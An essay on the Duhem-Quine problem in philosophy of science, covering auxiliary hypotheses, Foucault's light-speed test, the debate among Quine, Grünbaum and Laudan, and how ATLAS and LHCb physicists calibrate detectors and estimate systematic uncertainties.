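# The Duhem-Quine problem in large-scale experiments: how auxiliary hypotheses are kept fixed and when a test can be called crucial

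## Why a failed prediction does not show which assumption is wrong

The Duhem-Quine problem concerns what scientists can learn when an experiment does not match a theory's prediction. To predict what an instrument will register, a physicist needs the theory and further assumptions, which philosophers call auxiliary hypotheses, about how the instrument works, what else is happening near it, and whether the calculation is accurate enough. If the instrument registers a different value, then the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false, but logic does not settle which.

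Pierre Duhem (1861–1916), a French physicist and historian of science, described the problem in his 1906 book *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory*. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine revived it in 1951 and made a much stronger claim. Critics have often attacked Duhem for this claim, which only Quine made.

The difficulty matters in practice in physics, where a large experiment can take decades and involve thousands of people who hope it will settle something. Physicists call an experiment crucial when they design it to choose between rival theories. Duhem held that physics has no crucial experiments in the strict sense, partly because a failed prediction does not show which assumption is wrong.

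### The logical form of a failed test

Write T for the theory under test, A₁ to Aₙ for the assumptions, and O for the observation that they jointly predict. The reasoning runs:

Suppose a theory T and auxiliary hypotheses A₁, …, Aₙ together imply that an observation O will occur. If O does not occur, at least one of T, A₁, …, Aₙ is false, but the failed prediction alone does not show which.

This form of inference, modus tollens, is valid, but its conclusion is weak. One theory and n assumptions can be true or false in 2ⁿ⁺¹ combinations, and the failed prediction excludes only the one in which all of them are true. With ten assumptions, 2,047 combinations remain, and T is true in 1,023 of them. A successful prediction does not prove T true, since some other set of hypotheses might imply the same O.

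This problem affects some laws less than others, and Gillies (1995), in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, points out that some can be tested almost on their own. Under Kepler's first law, each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. A long run of observed positions that fit no such ellipse would refute the law, although the astronomer still has to trust the telescope. Newton's theory of motion and gravity, by contrast, implies nothing about a planet's path until an astronomer adds further assumptions, for instance that only gravity acts on the planets, that the Sun is far heavier than they are, and that no planets are missing from the list.

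Nineteenth-century astronomers found that neither Uranus nor Mercury moved exactly as they had calculated from Newton's theory. Adams and Leverrier attributed the discrepancy in Uranus's orbit to an unknown planet and calculated its position, and in 1846 observers found Neptune within a degree of the predicted place. Mercury's closest point to the Sun advanced too fast, by about 41 seconds of arc per century on Newcomb's 1898 figure. Leverrier again proposed an unknown planet, Vulcan, inside Mercury's orbit, but nobody could find it. In 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity, which replaced Newton's theory, gave an additional advance of about 43 seconds, well within Newcomb's margin of error. The failed predictions alone could not show that the error lay in the assumed list of planets for Uranus but in Newton's theory for Mercury.

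### Foucault's comparison of light in air and in water

Duhem's main example comes from optics. In the early nineteenth century, physicists had two theories of light. The emission theory, conceived by Newton and adopted by Laplace and Biot, held that light consists of tiny projectiles. The wave theory of Huygens, Young and Fresnel held that light is a vibration travelling through a medium called the ether. Both theories can explain why a ray bends towards the perpendicular as it enters water, but the emission theory requires light to travel faster in water than in air, while the wave theory requires it to travel more slowly.

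Suppose a ray meets the water at an angle i from the perpendicular and continues below the surface at a smaller angle r. In the emission theory, light consists of projectiles, which the water attracts when they come very close to it. The pull acts at right angles to the surface, so it speeds a projectile up in that direction and does not change its motion along the surface. If the speeds in air and water are v₁ and v₂, then v₁ sin i = v₂ sin r, and since r is smaller than i, v₂ must be greater than v₁. Given the measured bending, the theory predicts that light travels about a third faster in water than in air. In the wave theory, successive crests have to match up along the surface, which gives sin i / v₁ = sin r / v₂, so light should travel in water at about three quarters of its speed in air.

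François Arago saw that comparing the speeds of light in air and water would test the theories against each other, but the method he proposed proved unworkable. Léon Foucault modified it and carried it out in 1850. He reflected light from a rapidly turning mirror to a fixed mirror and back. The turning mirror rotated slightly during the round trip, so the returning light landed to one side, and a longer trip produced a larger shift. He sent one beam through air and another through water, which tinted it green, so he could tell the two spots apart and see which had shifted further. Light was slower in water, and Arago considered the emission theory refuted.

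Duhem did not dispute Foucault's measurement. In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, a chapter of his 1906 book, he wrote that it counted against the system of emission, meaning the whole group of propositions from which physicists had derived that light travels faster in water than in air. One of these propositions is that light consists of projectiles. Others concern the laws of motion that the projectiles obey and the forces between them and matter, such as the assumption that these forces act only close to the surface. Foucault's result did not show which proposition was false. Duhem added that if physicists had thought the task worthwhile, they would undoubtedly have built an emission optics that agreed with the experiment.

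That last remark is a confident guess, since Duhem did not produce such a system, but twentieth-century physics supplied something close to one. The derivation above assumes that a projectile's momentum is proportional to its speed. If momentum is instead inversely proportional to the light's wavelength, as in quantum theory, the same argument about motion along the surface gives the right bending together with a lower speed in water. Light can consist of particles after all, although they are very different from Newton's and nobody had proposed them in 1850. Biot, who had defended the emission theory for years by repeatedly correcting it, gave it up after Foucault's experiment. Duhem thought that logic did not require Biot to do so, but that good sense did, meaning the judgement physicists use where logic leaves a choice open.

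### Duhem's claim and Quine's

The name "Duhem-Quine" covers three separate ideas. Non-separability is the claim that a physicist can never test a hypothesis of physics in isolation. The ambiguity of refutation is the claim that a failed prediction does not show which hypothesis is wrong. Holism, which is stronger than both, is the claim that evidence bears only on the set of hypotheses as a whole.

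In *The Duhem Thesis*, Ariew (1984) reads Duhem as starting from non-separability and deriving the ambiguity from it. Duhem based non-separability on how physicists work. A physicist infers the electrical resistance of a coil from an instrument's reading, and relies on other parts of physics to build the instrument and interpret the reading. Duhem therefore compared a physicist whose theory is in trouble to a doctor, who must locate an illness from its effects on the whole body, and contrasted both with a watchmaker, who can take a watch apart and examine the wheels one at a time.

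Duhem confined his claim to physics because it rests on the use of instruments and mathematical theory. A physiologist, by contrast, can learn what a spinal nerve root does by cutting it and watching whether the animal still moves and feels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pierre Duhem* reports that in 1913, when other writers had extended the analysis to history and theology, Duhem replied that the method of physics differed from other methods more than it resembled them. The boundary is hard to defend where Duhem drew it, since he conceded that a physiologist who uses a thermometer accepts the physics behind it, and that the difference matters little logically. Gillies would still limit the claim, but not to physics as a whole or to physics alone. The law of refraction for glass belongs to physics and is open to direct refutation, while physiology and chemistry no doubt contain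 hypotheses that are not.

In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine (1951) argued that human knowledge, from geography to logic, forms a single fabric that touches experience only at its edges. When an observation conflicts with it, people have to change something, but they have wide latitude over what. Quine concluded that "any statement can be held true come what may" if one makes drastic enough adjustments elsewhere. Someone could keep even a statement about brick houses on a particular street, despite evidence against it, by pleading hallucination or altering the laws of logic. Conversely, any statement can be revised, including the laws of logic.

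Any actual test involves only part of science, although Quine wrote in 1951 that evidence tests science as a whole. Adams and Leverrier used many hypotheses to calculate the orbit of Uranus, but, as Gillies remarks, these did not include the proposition that bees collect nectar to make honey. Quine later called his 1951 formulation needlessly strong and wrote of clusters of sentences just large enough to imply something observable. Verhaegh argues in *Quine's 'Needlessly Strong' Holism* that Quine changed his emphasis but never thought the earlier view false. The smaller cluster is what matters for testing theories, because a physicist can at least try to write it down.

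### Grünbaum's and Laudan's replies

The philosopher of science Adolf Grünbaum argued against the idea that a hypothesis can always survive a failed prediction. Suppose that a hypothesis H and auxiliary assumptions A together imply O, but the experimenter observes not-O. To keep H as part of an explanation of the result, someone must replace A with an A′ such that H and A′ together imply not-O. Grünbaum argued that logic does not guarantee that a suitable A′ exists, and that whether one does depends on the physics of each case.

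Grünbaum acknowledged that there are trivial ways round this. One can take not-O as the new assumption, which guarantees the implication but explains nothing. One can also change what the words mean. In an example that Verhaegh retells, someone who has drunk ordinary buttermilk without harm could still assert that "ordinary buttermilk is highly toxic" by deciding that "ordinary buttermilk" now means arsenic. Quine's thesis is true but uninteresting if such moves count, and unproven if they do not. Quine replied in a 1962 letter that the thesis was "probably trivial" as *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* had used it, and that changes of meaning did not trouble him because he doubted that one could separate meaning from fact.

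Grünbaum's objection does not apply to Duhem. Laudan (1965) observed in *Grünbaum on "The Duhemian Argument"* that Duhem never promised a successful rescue. Duhem described one physicist who protects the basic hypotheses by adding corrections and another who replaces them, and he allowed each to be content only if the result agreed with experiment. A rescue does sometimes succeed. In an experiment that Duhem discussed at length, Otto Wiener tested F. E. Neumann's proposition about the direction in which polarized light vibrates and did not find the interference bands that it implied. Henri Poincaré then showed that Neumann's proposition could stand if physicists took the intensity of light to depend on the potential energy of the vibration instead of its kinetic energy. Poincaré met Grünbaum's demand, which is a fair one to make of anyone who blames an assumption, because he made a real change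 to a physical assumption, with consequences of its own.

A physicist may be right to suspect an assumption even without a replacement for it, because the ambiguity requires only that A could be false. Grünbaum's argument therefore defeats the claim that any hypothesis can go on explaining the data, but it does not defeat the claim that a failed prediction leaves open which assumption is wrong.

In his later essay *Demystifying Underdetermination*, Larry Laudan accepts that people can cling to any belief, but argues that Quine did not show this is always reasonable. Laudan also grants that indefinitely many theories imply any finite body of evidence. This is a form of underdetermination, which means that the available evidence does not single out one theory. But it does not follow that every theory fits the evidence, or that those that fit are equally well supported. To show that it is always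 reasonable to keep a theory, Quine would have had to examine the rules by which scientists weigh evidence and show that none ever favours one theory over another. He examined only one, that scientists should reject a theory with a known counterexample, and showed at most that this rule is not enough.

Elliott Sober gives the example, discussed by Verhaegh, of a woman who takes a pregnancy test. Her conclusion depends on the assumption that the kit is reliable, but neither result gives her a reason to revise her opinion of the kit. For that she would need a different experiment, such as trying the kit on people whose condition she already knows. Verhaegh answers on Quine's behalf that she can still blame the kit without violating logic, which is all Quine meant, and that Quine also recognized norms beyond logic, including simplicity and a preference for disturbing existing beliefs as little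 as possible. On this reading the two sides are close, though Laudan takes such norms to be rules of evidence and Quine called them pragmatic.

Duhem's modest thesis survives the exchange. In most of physics, a failed prediction refutes a group of hypotheses, and blaming any one of them requires a further reason. Strong holism fails because there may be much better reasons to trust one member of the group than another. Whether a physicist may blame the theory then depends on how good the grounds for each assumption are, and finding such grounds is a large part of the work in an experiment.

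### Collider physics and the question of scale

Particle physicists do this work on a larger scale than almost anyone else. Their accepted theory, the Standard Model, covers the known elementary particles and all the forces between them except gravity. They test it with colliders, which accelerate two beams of particles and steer them into each other. The largest, the Large Hadron Collider at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, sends protons in both directions around a 27-kilometre ring. Some of the collision energy turns into new particles, most of which decay almost at once into more familiar ones.

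A detector the size of a building surrounds the point where the beams meet and records the tracks and energies of whatever flies out. The record of one crossing of the beams is called an event. Physicists search the events for signal, meaning those produced by the process they are looking for. Events that look similar but come from other processes are called background. The Higgs boson, a particle that experimenters at CERN discovered in 2012, sometimes decays into two photons, but ordinary collisions produce far more photon pairs. No one can tell whether a particular pair came from a Higgs boson, so the evidence is a surplus of pairs over the number that background alone would give.

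Physicists rely heavily on simulation to predict what number to expect. One program generates artificial events according to a theory, a second calculates how the detector would respond to each, and analysts treat the output like real data. The prediction therefore depends on both the theory under test and many assumptions about the apparatus.

Physicists state the size of a surplus in sigma, or standard deviations. Suppose an analysis should find 10,000 background events. Chance makes such a count vary by about its square root, here 100, so a count of 10,300 is three sigma above expectation. Chance produces a surplus at least that large about once in 740 tries, and one of five sigma, the level at which particle physicists by convention claim a discovery, about once in 3.5 million. Both probabilities assume that the expected background of 10,000 is correct. If the assumptions behind that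 number make it three per cent too low, the three-sigma surplus disappears. This is an example of Duhem's problem, because the count alone does not show whether those assumptions are wrong.

There are thousands of such assumptions. They include the calibration of each part of the detector, the intensity of the beams, the distribution of momentum inside the proton, the approximations in each background calculation and the behaviour of the software. The two largest collaborations at CERN, ATLAS and CMS, have about three thousand scientists each. Different teams are responsible for different assumptions, and theorists outside the collaborations supply many of the calculations. An advantage of dividing the work is that the people who calibrate photon energy mostly do so without regard to any one result that depends on it, but a single mistake can affect dozens of results. Duhem noted that a physiologist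 who reads a thermometer trusts the physicists, and that physicists have to trust their own ideas or those of other physicists. At a collider, an analyst who finds that a prediction has failed may never have met the colleague whose calibration caused the failure.

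## Listing the assumptions between a theory and a measured result

To decide which assumption to doubt, a physicist needs to know what the assumptions are. One way to find them is to follow a single measurement from the collision to the published number and note what must be assumed at each step. Beauchemin, a member of the ATLAS collaboration, did this in *Autopsy of measurements with the ATLAS detector at the LHC* (2017). The philosophers Ritson and Staley later examined the same case in *How uncertainty can save measurement from circularity and holism* (2020).

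In *Study of jets produced in association with a W boson* (2012), ATLAS tested quantum chromodynamics (QCD), the part of the Standard Model that describes the strong force between quarks and gluons. It measured how often proton collisions produce a W boson together with one or more jets, and how this rate varies with the momentum of the jets. The W boson is a heavy particle that transmits the weak force. It decays long before it can reach the detector, in this case into an electron and a neutrino. Jets, which often accompany a W, are narrow sprays of particles that form when a quark or gluon flies out of the collision. The data were collected in 2010, when the protons collided at a total energy of 7,000 gigaelectronvolts (GeV). Particle physicists also state masses and momenta in GeV, and a proton's mass is just under 1 GeV.

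### How a proton's momentum is shared

Quarks and gluons together make up the proton, and physicists call them partons. A W usually comes from a collision between one parton from each proton, and each parton carries only part of its proton's momentum. A parton distribution function, f(x, Q), gives the probability density for finding a certain type of parton with a fraction x of the momentum, in a collision at energy scale Q. The predicted rate is

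σ = Σ ∫∫ f₁(x₁, Q) f₂(x₂, Q) σ̂₁₂ dx₁ dx₂

where σ̂₁₂ is the rate at which the two partons produce a W, which theorists calculate from QCD, and the sum runs over all types of parton. Two partons collide with √(x₁x₂) times the energy of the protons. The mass of the W is about 80 GeV, so x₁x₂ has to be at least (80/7,000)², or about 0.00013. Two partons that each carry 1.1 per cent of their proton's momentum are just enough.

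Theorists cannot derive the distribution functions from QCD alone. Several groups fit them to earlier data, and their fits differ. If the data disagree with the predicted rate, the fault may lie in the fit and not in QCD. ATLAS found such a disagreement for jets close to the beam direction and suggested that physicists may not know well enough how many gluons carry a large share of a proton's momentum. One aim of the measurement was to learn more about these functions, although its simulations already assume a version of them. Physicists use their uncertainty estimates to limit the effect of this circularity.

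### From the collision to the published number

**Trigger.** The LHC's beams normally cross about 40 million times a second, and ATLAS can store only a minute fraction of the events. Karaca's *Lessons from the Large Hadron Collider for model-based experimentation* describes how a trigger, a system of electronics and software, selects which events to keep while the collisions are still happening. For the W measurement, the trigger kept events with an energy deposit of at least 15 GeV that looked like an electron's. ATLAS assumed that the trigger caught 99 ± 0.5 per cent of the relevant electrons, based on its measurements of Z boson decays into two electrons.

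**Data quality.** ATLAS reviews a sample of the recorded data, then the whole set, and gives analysts only the data that pass. Analysts rely on the reviewers having noticed when part of the detector was malfunctioning.

**Reconstruction.** Software turns electrical signals into tracks, electrons and jets. It estimates a jet's energy by adding up the deposits in the calorimeter, the part of the detector that absorbs particles, and multiplying the sum by a correction that ATLAS derived from simulated events. The neutrino leaves no signal. Since the partons have almost no sideways momentum before they collide, physicists assume that the sideways momenta of everything that comes out add up to zero, and they assign whatever is missing to the neutrino. Each beam crossing produced an average of 2.1 collisions, so ATLAS also had to discard jets whose tracks pointed to the wrong collision.

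**Selection cuts.** Analysts keep only events that meet set requirements, called cuts. Here the electron needed at least 20 GeV of sideways momentum, the neutrino more than 25 GeV and each jet more than 30 GeV. Physicists choose cuts based on what they expect a W to look like, and Beauchemin calls this step "highly theory-laden".

**Background subtraction.** Some background events pass the cuts. For example, a W can decay into a tau, a heavier relative of the electron, which then decays into an electron. A Z can decay into two electrons, one of which the detector misses. For most such processes, ATLAS simulated the events and subtracted the number that passed. Its physicists did not trust a simulation to show how often a jet is mistaken for an electron, so they took a control sample of real events that narrowly failed the electron requirements. They then estimated how many of these misidentified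 jets were in the main sample by fitting its distribution of missing momentum with two shapes, one from the control sample and one from simulation. The simulated shape includes the W events themselves, so, as Beauchemin points out, a method meant to rely on data brings in further assumptions about the process being measured.

**Simulation and correction for detector effects.** ATLAS simulated W events with the program Alpgen and used them to calculate how often a jet whose true momentum lies in one range is measured in another. It then used this to estimate the true distribution from the measured one, a procedure called unfolding. ATLAS also corrected for lost events, including a correction of about 30 per cent in the electron data for electrons that the software failed to reconstruct.

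**Luminosity.** To turn a number of events into a rate, physicists need to know the luminosity, which measures how many chances there were for the process to happen. They calibrate it by moving the two beams across each other and watching how the number of collisions changes. In 2010 the uncertainty in ATLAS's luminosity was 3.4 per cent. ATLAS's *A transformative leap in physics* reports an uncertainty of 0.8 per cent for the data from 2015 to 2018.

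### The cross-section formula

Physicists state the rate of a process as a cross section, which has the units of an area. One picobarn is 10⁻⁴⁰ square metres. In *Measurement of W± and Z-boson production cross sections in pp collisions* (2016), ATLAS calculated the total rate of W production from

σ = (N − B) / (L × A × C)

- N is the number of candidate events, which are those that pass the trigger and the cuts.
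- B is the expected number of background events among them.
- L is the luminosity added up over the whole period, in inverse picobarns. With 100 inverse picobarns, a process with a cross section of one picobarn happens about 100 times.
- A, the acceptance, is the fraction of all W decays in which the particles have directions and momenta that the measurement covers. Theorists have to calculate it, because the detector gives no information about the rest.
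- C, the correction factor, is the number of simulated events that pass the selection divided by the number that fall within the covered range. It mainly accounts for what the detector and the software miss.

Suppose there are 540,000 candidates, 60,000 of them background, and L is 100 inverse picobarns, A is 0.4 and C is 0.6. Then σ is 480,000 / (100 × 0.4 × 0.6), or 20,000 picobarns. These figures are close to real ones, since ATLAS found about 20,600 picobarns at 13,000 GeV.

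Chance changes a count of 540,000 by about 735, which shifts the result by 0.15 per cent. Errors in the assumptions can shift it much more. If the true value of C is 0.57, the cross section is 21,050 picobarns, about 5 per cent higher. If the background is 20 per cent larger than assumed, the cross section is 19,500. In the ATLAS result for positively charged W bosons, the statistical uncertainty was 20 picobarns out of 11,830, while luminosity contributed 250 and the other assumptions 320. More data would reduce only the statistical uncertainty, unless physicists also used the data to check the assumptions. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) explains that a systematic effect can shift every repetition in the same direction.

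Physicists can avoid one of these assumptions by leaving out A and reporting only the fiducial cross section, which is the rate within the covered range. For W and Z bosons, the ATLAS paper *Precise measurements of W- and Z-boson transverse momentum spectra* (2024) gives the uncertainty in A as typically 2 per cent, while *Measurements of W and Z boson production in pp collisions* (2018) gives the theoretical uncertainty in C as below 0.2 per cent. The W-plus-jets study reports only fiducial cross sections to avoid relying on A, and theorists calculate their predictions for the same range.

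For that study, ATLAS estimated how far each assumption could move the result, for example by shifting the simulated jet energies and repeating the whole analysis. The table gives the main effects, in per cent, on the cross section in the electron data.

| Assumption | One or more jets | Four or more jets |
|---|---|---|
| Energy scale of jets and other deposits | +9.0, −6.6 | +37, −35 |
| Electron identification | +4.3, −4.0 | +10, −9 |
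| Luminosity | +3.8, −3.6 | +9, −8 |
| Choice of simulation for unfolding | ±1.5 | ±6 |
| Shape of the background from jets that pass for electrons | ±0.7 | ±11 |
| Trigger efficiency for electrons | +0.6, −0.5 | ±1 |
| Calculated rate of top-quark pairs | ±0.3 | ±10 |

The calculated rate of top-quark pairs has little effect in the first column but a large one in the second, because these pairs make up about 54 per cent of the events with four or more jets. A list of assumptions is therefore of limited use until someone works out how much each one affects a given result.

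### Six kinds of assumption

A wrong assumption can make a correct theory appear to fail or a false theory appear to pass. Each kind of assumption in the W measurement could cause either error.

*Accepted physics* includes the conservation of momentum and the known rates of background processes. If some collisions produced an electron and an unknown particle that escaped detection, ATLAS would count these events as W bosons, and QCD would seem to predict too few. An error in a background rate could also hide a failure of QCD. If theorists had overestimated the production of top quarks, ATLAS would have subtracted too much and might have removed a real surplus of W bosons with four jets. The calculated rate was 165 picobarns, and ATLAS had measured 171 in the same data, with a statistical uncertainty of 20. This agreement is reassuring but leaves room for an error of ten per cent.

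Errors about the apparatus can change the number of events counted. Jets become much rarer as their momentum rises, so if the calorimeter reads slightly high, many jets that belong just below 30 GeV end up above it, and ATLAS finds too many events. If it reads low, the missing jets could cancel a real excess. According to *Examples of statistical practice in elementary particle physics* (2020), most of the infamous wrong results in particle physics came from a faulty description of the apparatus or the procedure.

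*Simulation* can hide a failure in a less obvious way. The unfolding method that ATLAS used starts from a simulated distribution based on QCD and improves it step by step with the data. If the analysts stop too early, the result stays too close to that first guess. ATLAS repeated the unfolding with a second program, Sherpa, and the cross section for one or more jets changed by only 1.5 per cent. But both programs rest on QCD, so this comparison would not reveal an error that they share. Simulation can also make a correct theory look wrong. If the simulated detector finds more electrons than the real one, C is too large and the measured rate is too low.

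The *rules of analysis* are choices that physicists could reasonably have made differently, such as the cuts and the definition of a jet. ATLAS set the threshold for jets at 30 GeV partly to make comparison with other experiments easier. A failure of QCD that affected only softer jets would not have appeared in the main results, although an appendix repeats the analysis with a threshold of 20 GeV. Analysts who adjust the cuts after seeing the data can produce a false surplus.

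*Statistical conventions* determine how large a disagreement has to be before it counts. Calculations in QCD contain two energy scales that would drop out of an exact answer but affect an approximate one. Theorists vary both by a factor of two in each direction, a choice that QCD does not dictate, and treat the spread in the answers as the uncertainty. The lecture notes *Physics at the LHC Run-2 and Beyond* (2016) call it very difficult or impossible to estimate a one-sigma error for many theoretical sources, and recommend conservative values. These larger uncertainties make physicists less likely to reject a correct theory but more likely to keep a false one.

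The last kind is the *calculation of the theory's own prediction*. In the W-plus-jets study, ATLAS added up the sideways momenta of the electron or muon, the neutrino and all the jets in each event. It compared the distribution of this sum with a calculation by the program BlackHat-Sherpa, and the two disagreed where the sum was large. The calculation was precise for events with one jet, but it left out events in which three or more quarks or gluons fly out, which are common when the sum is large. The program Alpgen treats each case more crudely but includes events with up to five, and it described the data well. Both programs calculate the consequences of QCD, so ATLAS had good reason to blame the approximation and not the theory. The argument is not conclusive, because Alpgen has settings that affect how well it fits.

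### A trigger that excluded the events sought

Physicists can correct a calibration error years later if the data still exist, but they cannot recover an event that the trigger discarded. The history of neutral currents shows how much this can matter. When a neutrino strikes a nucleus, it often turns into a muon, a heavier relative of the electron. In a neutral-current event, it remains a neutrino and flies off unseen, leaving only the debris of the collision. In the 1960s, textbooks on the weak force taught that such events do not occur.

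Galison (1983), in *How the first neutral-current experiments ended*, describes how physicists from Harvard, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin designed a neutrino experiment, later called E1A, for the new Fermilab accelerator. They mainly wanted to find the W boson and study the inside of the proton. Their circuits were to record an event only if a muon entered the far part of the detector, a trigger they had borrowed from an earlier experiment that needed it to keep out irrelevant events. Galison notes that, with this trigger, the planned experiment could not have found neutral currents "even in principle".

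In 1971 the Dutch physicist Gerard 't Hooft proved that theories of the type that predicted neutral currents were mathematically sound, and physicists began to take them seriously. The encyclopedia article *Experiment in Physics* (1998) reports that the experimenters changed the trigger only after others had stressed to them how important the search was. *The discoveries of weak neutral currents in the US* (Sulak, 2023), a talk by a member of the team, gives the fraction of neutrino events without a muon in the 1973 data as about 0.29. Physicists later accepted these events as neutral currents. The original trigger would have discarded them, and every recorded event would have contained a muon, as the textbooks led people to expect.

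The ATLAS trigger is broader, but it also depends on theory. Karaca shows that its criteria mainly list the energetic particles and jets that the Standard Model and its proposed extensions predict. *A case study in experimental exploration* (Karaca 2017) attributes this choice to a general strategy for selecting data rather than to the individual models. The criteria would still accept an unforeseen particle that decayed into an energetic electron. If a new particle decayed only into low-momentum particles, ATLAS would discard most of the events that contained it, and the recorded data would give analysts little reason to suspect that anything was missing.

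## Testing the assumptions separately from the theory

After a failed prediction, physicists can reasonably keep an assumption if their reasons for trusting it do not come from the theory under test. To test an assumption A₁, they look for a new observation, O′, that follows from A₁ and further assumptions B, without the theory T. If O′ occurs, it supports A₁ whether T is true or false. ATLAS's check of its trigger with Z boson decays was a test of this kind, because the result does not depend on whether QCD predicts jet momentum correctly. The unfolding had less independent support, because its simulations rely on QCD.

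The new test also faces Duhem's problem, since O′ depends on B as well. But a false A₁ can pass only if an error in B happens to hide it, and physicists can make that less likely by testing A₁ again with a different B. In *Model Choice and Crucial Tests*, Mättig and Stöltzner (2018) argue that strategies established in earlier precision experiments let physicists avoid this kind of underdetermination when they discovered the Higgs boson.

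### Franklin's strategies

Allan Franklin, a philosopher and historian of physics, has collected the arguments physicists use to show that a result is genuine and not an effect of the apparatus. *Experiment in Physics*, which Franklin co-wrote, sets them out together with two from the philosopher Ian Hacking.

Several ways of testing an apparatus involve checking it against a known result. In calibration, physicists check that it reproduces a familiar phenomenon. They might point a new type of spectrometer, which separates light by wavelength, at hydrogen and see whether it shows the Balmer series, a set of lines whose wavelengths they already know. They can also look for an artefact they expect. Chemists who measured the infrared spectra of organic molecules sometimes had to mix the substance into an oil paste, and when the spectrum of the oil appeared as expected, they had more reason to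 trust the rest. Hacking's strategy of intervention is similar. Someone who injects fluid into a cell under a microscope expects the cell to change shape, and seeing it do so is a reason to trust the microscope.

Calibration needs care when the known phenomenon is close to the disputed one. The physicist Morpurgo looked for free quarks, which would carry one third or two thirds of the electron's charge. His apparatus, a modern version of the one Robert Millikan used to measure that charge, at first gave values spread over a continuous range. Experiments since Millikan's had strongly supported whole multiples of a single charge, so Morpurgo suspected the apparatus. After he moved its metal plates further apart, it gave only whole multiples. Such an adjustment could hide a real fractional charge. But a continuous range fitted neither whole nor fractional charges, so he had a good reason to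 suspect the apparatus before he knew which result the adjustment would produce.

Another strategy is to eliminate the alternatives. Scientists who reported electric discharges in Saturn's rings argued that telemetry faults, interactions with the planet's surroundings, lightning and dust could not explain the signals. Such an argument can fail if the list omits a possible explanation. Independent confirmation helps. Both Voyager spacecraft recorded the same signals, but they were built to the same design and could share a fault. Hacking gives a stronger example, in which biologists see the same pattern of dots in cells with light and electron microscopes. These work by different physical processes, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if both produced the same false pattern.

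Sometimes the results make a fault in the apparatus implausible. Galileo's primitive telescope might have created spots of light near Jupiter, but it is unlikely to have created spots that were eclipsed and obeyed Kepler's third law, which relates the size of an orbit to its period. Millikan observed between one and two thousand changes in the charge on his drops, and every one was a small whole multiple of the same amount.

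In the 1960s, physicists searched for new particles by plotting the number of events against mass and looking for bumps, and they informally accepted a bump of three sigma. Chance alone produces about three deviations that large, up or down, in a thousand places on such plots. After someone pointed out how many plots they made each year, physicists raised the standard to four sigma, which reduces the expected number per thousand places to 0.06.

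Franklin's last two strategies rely on theory. Physicists trust an electron microscope or a radio telescope partly because well-supported theories explain how it works. They may also trust a result because it agrees with a well-supported theory of the phenomenon. In the discovery of the W boson, two experiments measured its mass as 81 ± 5 and 80 (+10, −6) GeV, and the electroweak theory had predicted 82 ± 2.4 GeV. Franklin rightly argues that a background effect would be very unlikely to match the prediction. But agreement with theory gives the least help with Duhem's problem, because the experiments were also testing that theory. Physicists cannot use the same agreement in full both to show that the detectors worked and to support the theory.

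Franklin does not present the strategies as rules. Physicists use as many as they conveniently can, and no combination guarantees a correct result.

### The same checks at a collider

At a collider, calibration usually starts with a particle whose properties earlier experiments have established. The mass of the Z boson is known to be 91.19 GeV, to within about two parts in 100,000. If the electron pairs from Z decays in a new detector cluster around 90.3 GeV, the detector is measuring electron energies about one per cent too low, and physicists can correct the readings. They then assume that the correction also holds for electrons with much more or much less energy than those from a Z.

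Next they measure efficiencies, the fractions of particles that the detector and its software find. LHCb, another experiment at the Large Hadron Collider, does this with the J/ψ, a particle of about 3.1 GeV that can decay into two muons or two electrons. *Measurement of lepton universality parameters in B+→K+ℓ+ℓ− and B0→K∗0ℓ+ℓ− decays* (2022) describes the method. The physicists select decays in which the tracking system has fully recorded one muon, while only part of the detector has registered the other. They know the second muon was there, so the fraction of cases in which the full tracking system also found it is the efficiency. The simulation agreed with this measurement for muons but not well enough for electrons, so they corrected the simulation.

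Analysts can use control samples to measure the background. Suppose they want to know how many background events are in the signal region, which contains the events that pass all their cuts. They reverse one cut to get a control sample that has almost no signal and should have four times as much background as the signal region. If the control sample contains 400 events, the expected background in the signal region is 400/4 = 100. The count of 400 has a statistical uncertainty of 20, so the estimate is 100 ± 5.

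The analysts no longer have to trust a simulation for the total background, but they now assume that the ratio of four is right. Suppose the signal region contains 130 events, an apparent surplus of 30. If the true ratio is 3.2, the background is 125 and the surplus is only 5. A larger control sample would reduce the ± 5 uncertainty but would not correct the ratio. Analysts can test the ratio by applying the same reversed cut to a process they already understand, and they include any remaining doubt in the systematic uncertainty.

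Physicists also have to check the simulation as a whole. LHCb corrects its simulated events in several steps, two of which use machine learning, so that they match real J/ψ decays. The J/ψ particles come from the decay of B mesons, which contain a heavy beauty quark or antiquark. LHCb applies the corrections derived from neutral B mesons to charged ones, and the reverse, so that it does not use the same events both to correct the simulation and to make the measurement. It then measures the ratio of J/ψ decays into muons to those into electrons. Earlier experiments found the two equally common to within 0.4 per cent, so the corrected ratio should be 1. In the 2022 analysis the corrections shifted the ratio by about 25 per cent, and it came out at 1.047 ± 0.024 for charged B mesons and 1.028 ± 0.024 for neutral ones. The physicists also checked that the ratio stayed roughly constant as they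 varied each of 44 quantities, such as the angle between the two muons or electrons.

### How LHCb's difference between electrons and muons disappeared

In the Standard Model, the photon, W and Z interact equally strongly with electrons and muons, a property called lepton universality. LHCb tested it with a decay in which roughly one charged B meson in a million turns into a lighter particle called a kaon and a pair of muons or electrons. R_K is the rate of the decay into muons divided by the rate of the decay into electrons. Theorists cannot calculate either rate precisely because of the strong force, but it affects both rates equally, so its effect cancels in the ratio and the prediction for R_K is 1.00 ± 0.01.

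Electrons are hard to measure at LHCb because they radiate photons as they pass through the detector, and LHCb finds about four decays into muons for every decay into electrons. To reduce the effect of this difference, its physicists compare each rare decay with the matching J/ψ decay:

R_K = (n_μ / j_μ) / (n_e / j_e)

Here n is the number of rare decays and j the number of J/ψ decays, each corrected for efficiency. In the 2022 analysis LHCb counted about 4,690 rare decays into muons and 1,190 into electrons, compared with 2,964,000 J/ψ decays into muons and 718,900 into electrons. Without the efficiency corrections these counts give 0.956, which is close to the final result because the difficulty of detecting electrons affects n_e and j_e in nearly the same way.

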